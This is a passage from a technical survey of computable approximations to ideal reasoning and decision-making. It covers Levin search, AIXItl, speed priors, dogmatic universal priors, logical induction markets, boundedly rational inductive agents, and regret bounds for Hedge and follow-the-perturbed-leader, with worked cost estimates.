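Planning also takes more computation than prediction when everything is finite. Predicting one bit requires the weights of two continuations. With 10 actions, 10 percepts and 10 cycles left, AIXI's formula requires a weight for each of 10²⁰ possible futures.

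### Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

Several computable methods keep part of this ideal. The simplest is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the time, and checks every output until one is correct. Hutter (2002) states in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that if some program p finds a solution, Levin search finds one without being given p, within 2^(ℓ(p)) times the time needed to run p and check its answer.

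The factor 2^(ℓ(p)) does not grow with the size of the problem, so Levin search has the best possible growth rate. If P = NP, it finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time whenever they exist. But the factor is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is only as long as about twelve characters of text. If such a program solves a problem in one second, including the check, Levin search could take 4 × 10²² years, about three trillion times the age of the universe. For a 20-bit program, it would take at most 12 days. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes versions restricted to smaller sets of programs, which solved toy machine learning problems that traditional methods had failed to solve.

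Levin search cannot find a good policy for an unknown environment, because there is no quick test of whether a policy is good. Hutter's own algorithm replaces the test with a proof. It spends 10% of its time listing mathematical proofs in search of programs that provably solve the problem within a known time bound, 10% evaluating those bounds, and 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far. Its running time on an input x is at most

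5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c

for any provably correct program with a provable time bound t. Suppose an undiscovered program multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n² log n steps, much faster than the best method known. If short proofs of its correctness and speed exist, Hutter's algorithm is already only about five times slower on large enough matrices.

The constant c is roughly 2 raised to the length of the proof in bits. If the shortest proof has 1,000 bits, the algorithm may have to check about 10³⁰¹ candidates before it starts the right program. *The New AI* points out that an additive constant is generally preferable to a multiplicative one, but that either can make universal search infeasible. The algorithm also needs an exact specification of the problem, which an agent in the world often lacks.

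### AIXItl

AIXItl applies the idea of searching for proofs to agents. It competes with all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle:

1. Before acting, it checks every string of a fixed length l_P to see whether it proves that some program never overstates its own expected reward.
2. It keeps the programs with such a proof and discards those longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
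4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate of its own expected reward is always at least as high as that of any program within these limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates. Because of these proofs, a high estimate guarantees a high expected reward under the universal prior.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. For programs of l = 100 bits that run for t = 10⁹ steps, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁹ steps per action. A machine that performs a billion steps per second would need 4 × 10²² years to choose one action. The proof search comes first and takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or about 6 × 10⁶⁴ if the proofs have only l_P = 200 bits. Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they describe.

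The guarantee also excludes programs that act well but cannot prove it. Since AIXItl can switch programs every cycle, a program may have to continue a plan that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

Hutter's example of a message encrypted with RSA illustrates that the unbounded theory leaves out computation time. The decoding rule is short, because it consists of factoring the public key and then applying a simple formula. AIXI therefore needs very little data to learn the rule, but a real agent with the same data still has to factor the key.

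### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compared his speed prior, S_Fast, with a variant of their own, S_Kt. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, then, up to a constant factor in S_Fast,

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

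Suppose a 100-bit program explains the data in 2⁴⁰ steps and a 120-bit program does so in 2¹⁰ steps. Solomonoff's prior favours the shorter program by a factor of about a million, whereas S_Kt favours the faster one by a factor of 1,024.

Predictors based on S_Fast and S_Kt both make only logarithmically many errors on a fixed sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. If a 100-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps, the bound for S_Fast allows about 333 errors in the first million bits, plus a constant. The corresponding bound for Solomonoff's predictor is 139. For random sources whose probabilities are easy to compute, S_Kt makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than a predictor that knows those probabilities. Filan and colleagues found no such guarantee for S_Fast.

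A program can compute S_Fast in exponential time and S_Kt in doubly exponential time. Neither can be computed in polynomial time, and the proof doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. If a polynomial-time program computed either prior, another program could use it to print a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the prior gives lower probability. A predictor using that prior should make few errors on this sequence, because the sequence takes only polynomial time to print, but the predictor would get every bit wrong. The same argument shows that Solomonoff's predictor, which learns every computable sequence, is not computable.

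On sequences that take polynomial time to print, S_Fast also takes polynomial time, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(2ℓ(p)), which is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit program. Filan and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk that always runs in polynomial time. Its user has to choose the time limit for the hypotheses in advance, and the method has no guarantee for sources that need more time.

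| Method | What it keeps | What it gives up | Cost for a 100-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI within ε, revised definition | Nearly the highest expected reward under the prior | A known stopping time | No bound |
| Levin search | The best growth rate | Problems without a quick check | 10³⁰ times the program's running and checking time |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | The best provable growth rate, within a factor of 5 | Programs without proofs, vague problems | Exponential in the length of the proof |
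| AIXItl | The highest provable claim within the limits l and t | Good policies without short proofs | 10³⁰ · t per action, after the proof search |
| S_Fast | Few errors on fixed sequences that are quick to print | Slower sequences, a guarantee for random sources, actions | A factor of up to 10⁶⁰ |

Experimental systems such as MC-AIXI-CTW, and neural networks trained to imitate Solomonoff's predictor, avoid these costs but lose the universal guarantees.

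### Bad universal priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice of universal computer can determine almost everything AIXI does. In 2003, Hutter had written that AIXI depends "slightly" on this choice.

Their main construction is the dogmatic prior, which can be built for any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". It uses an environment called hell, which behaves exactly as the original prior predicts until the agent first departs from π, and then gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior mixes hell with the original prior in the ratio 1 to ε. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

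With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out about 99% sure that it is in hell. Following π never changes this belief, because both hypotheses then predict the same percepts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from π can earn at most 1, and only in the remaining 1% of cases, so its expected value is less than 0.01. The agent therefore keeps following π if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It may do this forever, even if another action would give a reward of 1 in every cycle.

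Changing the universal computer does much less harm to prediction than to AIXI's choice of actions. With ε = 0.01, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the original one. Those 7 bits can determine every action AIXI ever takes, but they raise Solomonoff's error bound for a fixed sequence by only about ten mistakes.

Leike and Hutter drew several consequences:

- For any universal prior, there is another one whose AIXI scores almost as low as possible on the first prior's Legg-Hutter scale.
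- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", is almost the most intelligent one according to some universal prior.
- An agent rewarded for predicting bits can get stuck with a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. Suppose another policy does at least as well as π in every computable environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is therefore true but uninformative, because an agent that never acts is Pareto optimal too.

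Leike and Hutter agree that a dogmatic prior is an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the universal computer defining the prior and a reference computer can each imitate the other with a short program. This doesn't exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies, and it still requires choosing a natural reference computer. Bayesian agents learn to act optimally whatever their prior in some settings, such as when every state stays reachable and the agent looks further and further ahead. In general, though, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a universal computer.

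A dogmatic AIXI fails because of its prior. It already has unlimited computing power and maximizes expected reward perfectly, so more computing power would not help. AIXItl fails for lack of computing power, but unlimited computing power would still leave it with AIXI's problem, because it measures reward by the same kind of prior.

### Exploration and self-prediction

The usual fix is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this in bursts, and its average shortfall from the best achievable reward tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal computer defines the prior. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter gave a limit-computable version. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to another fix, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks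 a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the hypothesis's current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred would yield a hypothesis other than hell, and the agent could then try a forbidden action.

If hell is real, however, the agent loses everything in that one attempt. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. Its guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap, a state from which it can never recover the lost value, can therefore satisfy the guarantee by doing as well as is possible there.

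The newest result of this kind, in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), has the same weakness. The paper introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts the reward that will follow each available action without modeling its environment. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes acts at random. With suitable settings, its shortfall eventually stays within any chosen ε. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, achieves this in all computable environments if ε is below 1/4. But an agent that never stops acting at random will sooner or later try an irreversible action if it keeps having the chance.

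AIQI's guarantee also assumes that its hypotheses include the truth about its own future behaviour, which affects the rewards it has to predict. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, needs a similar assumption. AIXI does not meet this kind of assumption, because its hypotheses are all computable or approximable from below, and its own policy may be neither.

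Reflective oracles are one way to meet this assumption. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that call the oracle, and it answers at random where any definite answer would be wrong. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite, the oracle gives each answer with probability one half. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that limit-computable reflective oracles exist even when programs have more than two possible outputs. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a randomized anytime algorithm can therefore approximate a version of AIXI with such an oracle, but this version still models an agent with unlimited computing power.

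## Guarantees that hold in the limit for computable reasoners

AIXI is uncertain only about its environment, because it has unlimited computation to work out the consequences of every hypothesis. Someone betting on a remote digit of π, by contrast, is uncertain about the result of a computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

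### Beliefs as prices

The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner lists prices for some mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day n, written P_n(φ) = 0.75, means the reasoner considers φ 75% likely.

A theorem prover extends a list of proved statements each day. The list on day n, D_n, might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can read this list, but it should assign sensible probabilities to statements long before the prover reaches them.

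Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day n, a trader outputs a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. It must produce this rule in time polynomial in n, and the number of shares must vary continuously with the prices.

Requiring traders to be continuous prevents paradoxes of self-reference. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so a share is worth $1, and false at 50 cents or more, so a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

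A trader's net worth depends on which unproved sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate it in every world W that D_n leaves open, where a world labels each sentence true or false and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let T_i be the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

W(T_1 + … + T_n), over all days n and all worlds W consistent with D_n

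has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover confirms the sentence on day 20, the trader has risked at most $9.50 before then. By day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so this market is not a logical inductor.

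A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never proves or disproves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the prover proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

Classical coherence requires that nobody can make a sure profit from the agent's bets, including someone who already knows the digit of π. Logical induction weakens this requirement by covering only traders that compute their strategies efficiently and by letting them win any finite amount.

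### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every theorem prover of this kind. Their algorithm does the following on day n:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every polynomial-time trader. Each entry in the list is a program with a polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day.
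2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a trade could take a copy below its budget in some world that is still open, the algorithm scales the trade down.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

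Such prices always exist. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to a continuous adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the large trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. By the theorem, this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying lists of fractions one after another.

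The large trader's total gain is less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1. If some polynomial-time trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too, and that copy's share of the large trader would eventually earn more than $1. This contradicts the bound, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner with limited powers of deduction. They designed logical inductors to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties follow from these two. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would profit if the property failed.

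- Convergence: the price of every sentence settles on a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, earning 20 cents each time.
- Coherence in the limit: the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and a sentence never gets more than a sentence it implies.
- Timely learning: if a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2 and so on in polynomial time, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are.
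- Calibration: among sentences priced near 80 cents, the proportion that are true tends to 80%, if it settles at all.
- Open-mindedness: a sentence that the theorem prover's axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Timely learning is the most useful of these guarantees before the limit. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves that its output for that input is 0, 1 or 2, but this might take until day 2ⁿ. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives that statement a probability near 1 by day n. Its probabilities for the three possible outputs also add up to about 1, even while it cannot determine which output is correct.

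The condition in the calibration result matters because a reasoner's record can look very poor on most days even when its probabilities are sensible. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and for each group, one unpredictable digit of π determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But if the last group turns out to be true, at least 90% of the 1,111 sentences are true, and a much larger false group after it can make most of the sentences false.

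### Pricing the digits of π

A program can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so on day n a trader can bet with certainty on the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7". The inductor's prices for these statements therefore approach 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 when it is not.

Garrabrant and colleagues use digits much further out. Their nth statement is about digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its standard version, Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to write down. The statements are still short because they contain the expression Ack(n, n) instead of its value.

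The theorem requires these digits to be pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence of the statements in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If they are, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.10.

To see why, suppose the price stayed at 15 cents. A trader could sell shares at that price and pay out $1 whenever the digit was a 7. Over 1,000 settled bets, it would receive $150 and pay out about $100. Because all its open bets could lose, it would have to wait for old bets to settle before making many new ones, but its profit would still grow without limit. If the price stayed at 4 cents, a trader could buy shares and gain about 6 cents on each, on average.

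Savage's bettor was incoherent by the classical standard for assigning a probability of one tenth to each digit, but is right by this standard. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, and the theorem does not bound how long the price takes to get close to 10 cents.

### From beliefs to decisions

Logical inductors produce probabilities but do not choose actions. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that choosing the action with the highest expected utility under these probabilities fails, because the agent also needs to know what would happen if it took an action it will not take. Their own theory evaluates only rewards the agent actually receives.

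The agent faces a series of decisions. At time t it picks one of a finite number of options, estimates its reward as e_t, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward h_t. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for a set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: the average of e_t − r_t over the first T decisions has no positive limit, so any average excess shrinks to zero.
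- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent has to justify rejecting it. It must follow the hypothesis's recommendation on infinitely many occasions, and the sum of r_t − h_t over these tests must fall towards minus infinity along the times at which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose that in round t, one option's reward is the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ, and the other's is a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises exactly that reward is always correct, so a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. If the digits are unpredictable, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 gets an average reward of about 0.50 when tested, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it either. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 when the known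 amount is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6.

The same argument works for promises of 0.499 and so on. The agent may not overestimate, so it has to earn these amounts on average. To do that, it must nearly always choose the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and the known amount when that amount is 0.6. Its average reward then tends to 0.55, compared with 0.45 for always taking the known amount and 0.50 for always taking the digit.

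Oesterheld and colleagues avoid using regret as their standard. In one of their examples, minimizing regret also minimizes reward. An agent chooses option A with probability p. A pays 1/4 + p/2, and B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but earns only 0.25.

### An auction among hypotheses

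Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which lets it try again later.

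Each hypothesis starts with an empty account, and its allowances must add up to infinity. The total allowance across all hypotheses, averaged over decisions, must shrink to zero. The first schedule in the table is Oesterheld and colleagues' example, and the second also meets these requirements.

| Allowance for hypothesis number i at time t | Limit on average overestimation in the first million decisions | Decisions before hypothesis 10 can bid 0.5 |
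|---|---|---|
| 1/(t·i²) | 0.000024 | About 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1/(√t·i²) | 0.0033 | About 660 |

A more generous schedule lets the agent test new hypotheses sooner but allows larger errors. Even the second schedule is slow when there are many hypotheses. If a useful 100-bit program is number 2¹⁰⁰ on the list, it cannot bid 0.5 until about 10¹¹⁹ decisions have passed.

The agent's computation per decision needs to grow only slightly faster than that of its hypotheses. If every hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps at time t, the agent needs on the order of g(t)·q(t) steps, where q must grow without limit but can do so as slowly as one likes. If hypotheses take t² steps, for example, t² log log t steps are enough for the agent. The slower q grows, the more slowly the agent can add hypotheses to the auction.

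The extra factor is unavoidable if the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 infinitely often. If the agent took only on the order of g(t) steps, some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent does not choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, which violates coverage.

### When two such agents meet

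BRIAs can also learn to play games against each other. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4. A player can guarantee itself 1 point by always defecting.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any two-player game. If a pattern of play gives both players more on average than they can guarantee themselves with a fixed move, then some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a pair can converge to cooperating almost all the time. Conversely, if two BRIAs consider at least the simplest hypotheses, then in the limit each earns, on average, at least what it can guarantee itself with a fixed move.

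In rough outline, the proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma has both agents estimate that they will get 2 points. In most rounds they cooperate and get 3, so they do not overestimate. Occasionally one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than 2, and in exactly those rounds the other agent defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 therefore gets only 1, so each test lowers its record by 3 points. The agent can reject it forever, although defecting in an ordinary round would have given the agent 4.

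Repeated games have similar folk theorems, but those rely on players who care about future punishment, whereas a BRIA tries to maximize only its current reward. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this standard of rationality, but it does not imply that BRIAs will generally cooperate, because the proof constructs both agents together and times one agent's punishments to match the other's tests. Two separately built BRIAs might end up with little more than 1 point each.

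### What limit theorems leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. No one can therefore tell from a finite record of a reasoner's prices whether it meets the criterion. The same is true of BRIAs, because both of their conditions concern only what happens in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor whose axioms can describe computations has a computable deadline for all theorems, where a deadline is a day after which a theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every ε, a day that is a valid deadline if φ is provable. One could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a price of 1 − ε or lower after the deadline for some ε. If φ is unprovable, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds.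 One of the searches would therefore always finish and settle whether φ is provable, which no program can do for every sentence. The result does not exclude computable deadlines for restricted kinds of sentences.

The algorithm's proof does limit each trader's winnings. Its inequalities together imply that the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If each mistake in the prices earns this trader ten cents, it could profit from nearly 10³² mistakes before reaching the limit. The trader may also have to wait for a proof before it can count a profit, and the prices can be wrong about many other sentences in the meantime.

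The computing time that a "day" takes is not fixed either, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give no running time. If the traders deal in 100 sentences and the algorithm tries every combination of prices in whole cents, it has about 10²⁰⁰ combinations to check. The restriction to polynomial-time traders also depends partly on how one counts days. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders is also one for exponential-time traders if it is observed only on days that are further and further apart.

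For agents that act, long-run averages also don't show how much reward is lost during learning. A BRIA has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and a single test could lead the agent into a trap.

Critch and Krueger object that logical induction gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs. *Logical Induction*, which Critch co-wrote, had already conceded much of this. It describes its algorithm as impractical and compares it with Solomonoff's predictor, whose basic idea of weighting many predictors by their success is now common in machine learning. On this view, the criterion defines good reasoning under limited deduction, and finding efficient approximations is a separate task. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly argue that no theory could specify how an agent should best use ten hours of computing on any given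 problem, so they require only that the agent learn eventually.

This is a reasonable defence of the criterion as a definition, but the comparison with Solomonoff is too generous to logical induction in one respect. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but it has a useful error bound, which the logical induction algorithm lacks.

Recent work has not closed this gap. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still states the criterion in its 2016 form. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to statements of arithmetic yield probabilities that no program can compute, even when the requirements are weakened in the most natural way. A logical inductor's daily approximations are computable, but the limiting prices they approach are not, since a program that computed those prices could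 also decide provability.

There are new bounds on how fast Solomonoff's predictor converges, but no computer can run that predictor. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) considers sequences in which only some bits follow a computable pattern, such as when every even bit repeats the bit before it, and bounds the predictor's total error on those bits.

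## Regret bounds in online learning and what they cost to compute

Online learning, the theory of repeated decisions with feedback, provides algorithms that are computable and have explicit bounds after any number of rounds. Neither logical induction nor Solomonoff's predictor has both properties. But the bounds in online learning compare the learner only with a fixed list of options.

### External regret

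In the standard model, a learner has N options and makes T decisions. In round t it chooses option i with probability p_t(i) and then sees the loss ℓ_t(i) of every option, a number between 0 and 1. Its external regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the single best option in hindsight:

Regret = Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i)·ℓ_t(i) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i)

For example, if a commuter spends 40 hours in traffic over a year, and the best single route would have taken 35, the regret is 5 hours.

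An adversary who knows the learner's program may choose the losses, which don't have to follow any probability distribution, as long as the adversary can't foresee the learner's random draws. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, show why the learner has to randomize. Suppose a learner with two options always picks the one with the lower total loss so far. The options lose 0 and ½ in the first round, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 1, and so on. From the second round on, the leader loses 1 each time, so after 1,000 rounds the learner has lost about 1,000 and each option only about 500. An adversary can do this to any deterministic learner by giving a loss of 1 to whichever option the learner is about to choose and 0 to the rest.

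### Hedge

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's algorithm Hedge, a form of multiplicative weights, starts each option with a weight of 1. Once an option's losses total L, its weight is e^(−ηL), where η is a learning rate that the user sets. Hedge picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. For example, with η = 0.5 and total losses of 2, 5 and 9, the probabilities are about 80%, 18% and 2%.

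The proof of Hedge's regret bound follows the total weight W of all the options, which starts at N.

1. Each round multiplies option i's weight by e^(−η·ℓ(i)). Since p(i) is the option's share of the total weight, the round multiplies W by Σ p(i)·e^(−η·ℓ(i)).
2. Let a be the learner's expected loss in the round. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, the factor in step 1 is at most e^(−ηa + η²/8).
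3. After T rounds, W is therefore at most N·e^(−ηA + η²T/8), where A is the learner's total expected loss.
4. The best option, with total loss B, still has weight e^(−ηB), so W is at least that large.
5. Taking logarithms gives −ηB ≤ ln N − ηA + η²T/8, and therefore A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The learning rate η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and the bound becomes

Regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

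In other words, heavy losses for the learner shrink the total weight, but the total can't fall below the weight of the best option.

Hedge's bound requires no statistical assumption about the losses. It also doesn't require realizability, so none of the options has to be a correct model of the world. Hedge needs no prior, because the bound is the same whichever option turns out to be best, even though the equal starting weights resemble a prior. A user who doesn't know T in advance can start with a guess and adjust η as the run gets longer, which weakens the bound only slightly.

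Like any regret bound, this one guarantees good performance only if the comparison includes a good option. It also does not compare the learner with the best sequence of changing choices, which no learner can match in general.

### Enough data, too many weights

With T = 10⁶ rounds and N = 2²⁰ options, about a million, Hedge's regret bound is 2,633, or 0.0026 per round. With N = 2¹⁰⁰ it is 5,887, or 0.0059 per round, because the bound depends on the logarithm of N. There are 2¹⁰⁰ policies that answer yes or no to each of 100 possible observations, so a million rounds are enough to do nearly as well per round as the best of them.

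Computing time grows much faster than the regret bound as the number of options increases, because Hedge updates every option's weight in every round. With 2²⁰ options, a machine that makes a billion updates per second needs about a millisecond per round and less than 18 minutes for the whole run. With 2¹⁰⁰ options, a single round requires about 10³⁰ updates and takes the same machine about 40 trillion years.

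### Following the perturbed leader

Kalai and Vempala's method avoids this cost when the options share parts. Suppose a driver crosses a city of 50 by 50 blocks every day, from the south-west corner to the north-east corner, and only ever drives north or east. There are about 10²⁹ routes but only 5,100 street segments, and the time for a route is the sum of the times for its 100 segments. Each day the driver does the following:

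1. Add up the times observed so far on each segment.
2. Add a random amount to each total.
3. Take the route that is shortest according to these perturbed totals.

The random amounts keep an adversary from predicting the route. The last step runs an ordinary shortest-path program once, using only the 5,100 totals.

Kalai and Vempala prove a regret bound of 2√(DRAT), where D is the largest number of segments on which two routes can differ, R is the longest possible time for one route, and A is the largest possible sum of the times on all segments. If no segment takes more than a minute, then D = 200, R = 100 and A = 5,100. Over a million days, the bound is about 20 minutes a day. Hedge's bound for the same problem is 0.6 minutes a day, but only for someone who can store 10²⁹ weights. Going by these two bounds, the driver would need less computation than Hedge but about 1,200 times as many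 days of data to match it.

A lazy version of the method has the same expected loss and, on average, recalculates the route on at most about one day in ten. It works only if the traffic doesn't react to the driver's random draws.

The method needs losses that add up over the parts and a fast program for the offline problem of finding the best option when all the losses are known. The second requirement is hard to avoid. Kalai and Vempala note that an efficient low-regret learner also yields an efficient approximate solution to the offline problem. One can feed the learner the same losses repeatedly until its choices are nearly optimal. If even approximating the offline problem is intractable, so is low-regret learning.

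### A perfect optimizer is not enough

A fast offline program helps much less when an option's loss isn't a sum over parts it shares with other options. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied a learner with a perfect optimizer that returns the best option for any weighted list of the adversary's moves in a single step. With N options, the total computing time needed for a small average regret is about √N with the optimizer and about N without it. For N = 2¹⁰⁰, √N is about 10¹⁵ steps, or 13 days at a billion steps per second. These estimates leave out logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/ε² for an average regret of ε.

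The algorithm focuses on leaders, the options that have had the lowest total loss at some point. If at most √N options ever lead, the learner can track them and ignore the rest. If more do, a random sample of roughly √N options probably contains one that does nearly as well as the late leaders. The learner can rely on that sample until only about √N leaders are still to come.

Hazan and Koren base their lower bound on a hill-climbing problem. The landscape has N = 2^d places, each with d neighbours, and a single peak reachable from anywhere by walking uphill. Determining whether the peak's height is even or odd takes about √N height measurements, even for a randomized algorithm. In the corresponding game, two players each name a place. The player who names the higher place wins, but if both name the peak, the payoff depends on whether its height is even or odd.

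A best response to any list of places is the highest place next to one on the list. Unless the list includes the peak, this place is higher than everything on the list and wins every time. The optimizer can therefore answer correctly while revealing only one step uphill. Two learners with low regret would find the value of this game, which would answer the question about the peak, so they must also need about √N steps.

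This bound counts the places the learner has to examine, so it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. It applies to any learner that guarantees average regret below 1/16. The bound arises because the adversary can choose the order of the losses. If the examples came from a fixed distribution, the same optimizer could find a nearly optimal option from a number of examples proportional to log N. Hazan and Koren also show that when options are points in d-dimensional space and the losses are continuous but not convex, learning takes time exponential in d, even with the optimizer.

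### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

A learner's losses often depend on what other learners do. If both players in a zero-sum game have low external regret, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In other games, low external regret guarantees much less, because it does not account for patterns in the learner's own choices.

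Suppose a commuter takes route A on 50 days and route B on the other 50.

| | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days when the commuter takes A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Days when the commuter takes B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

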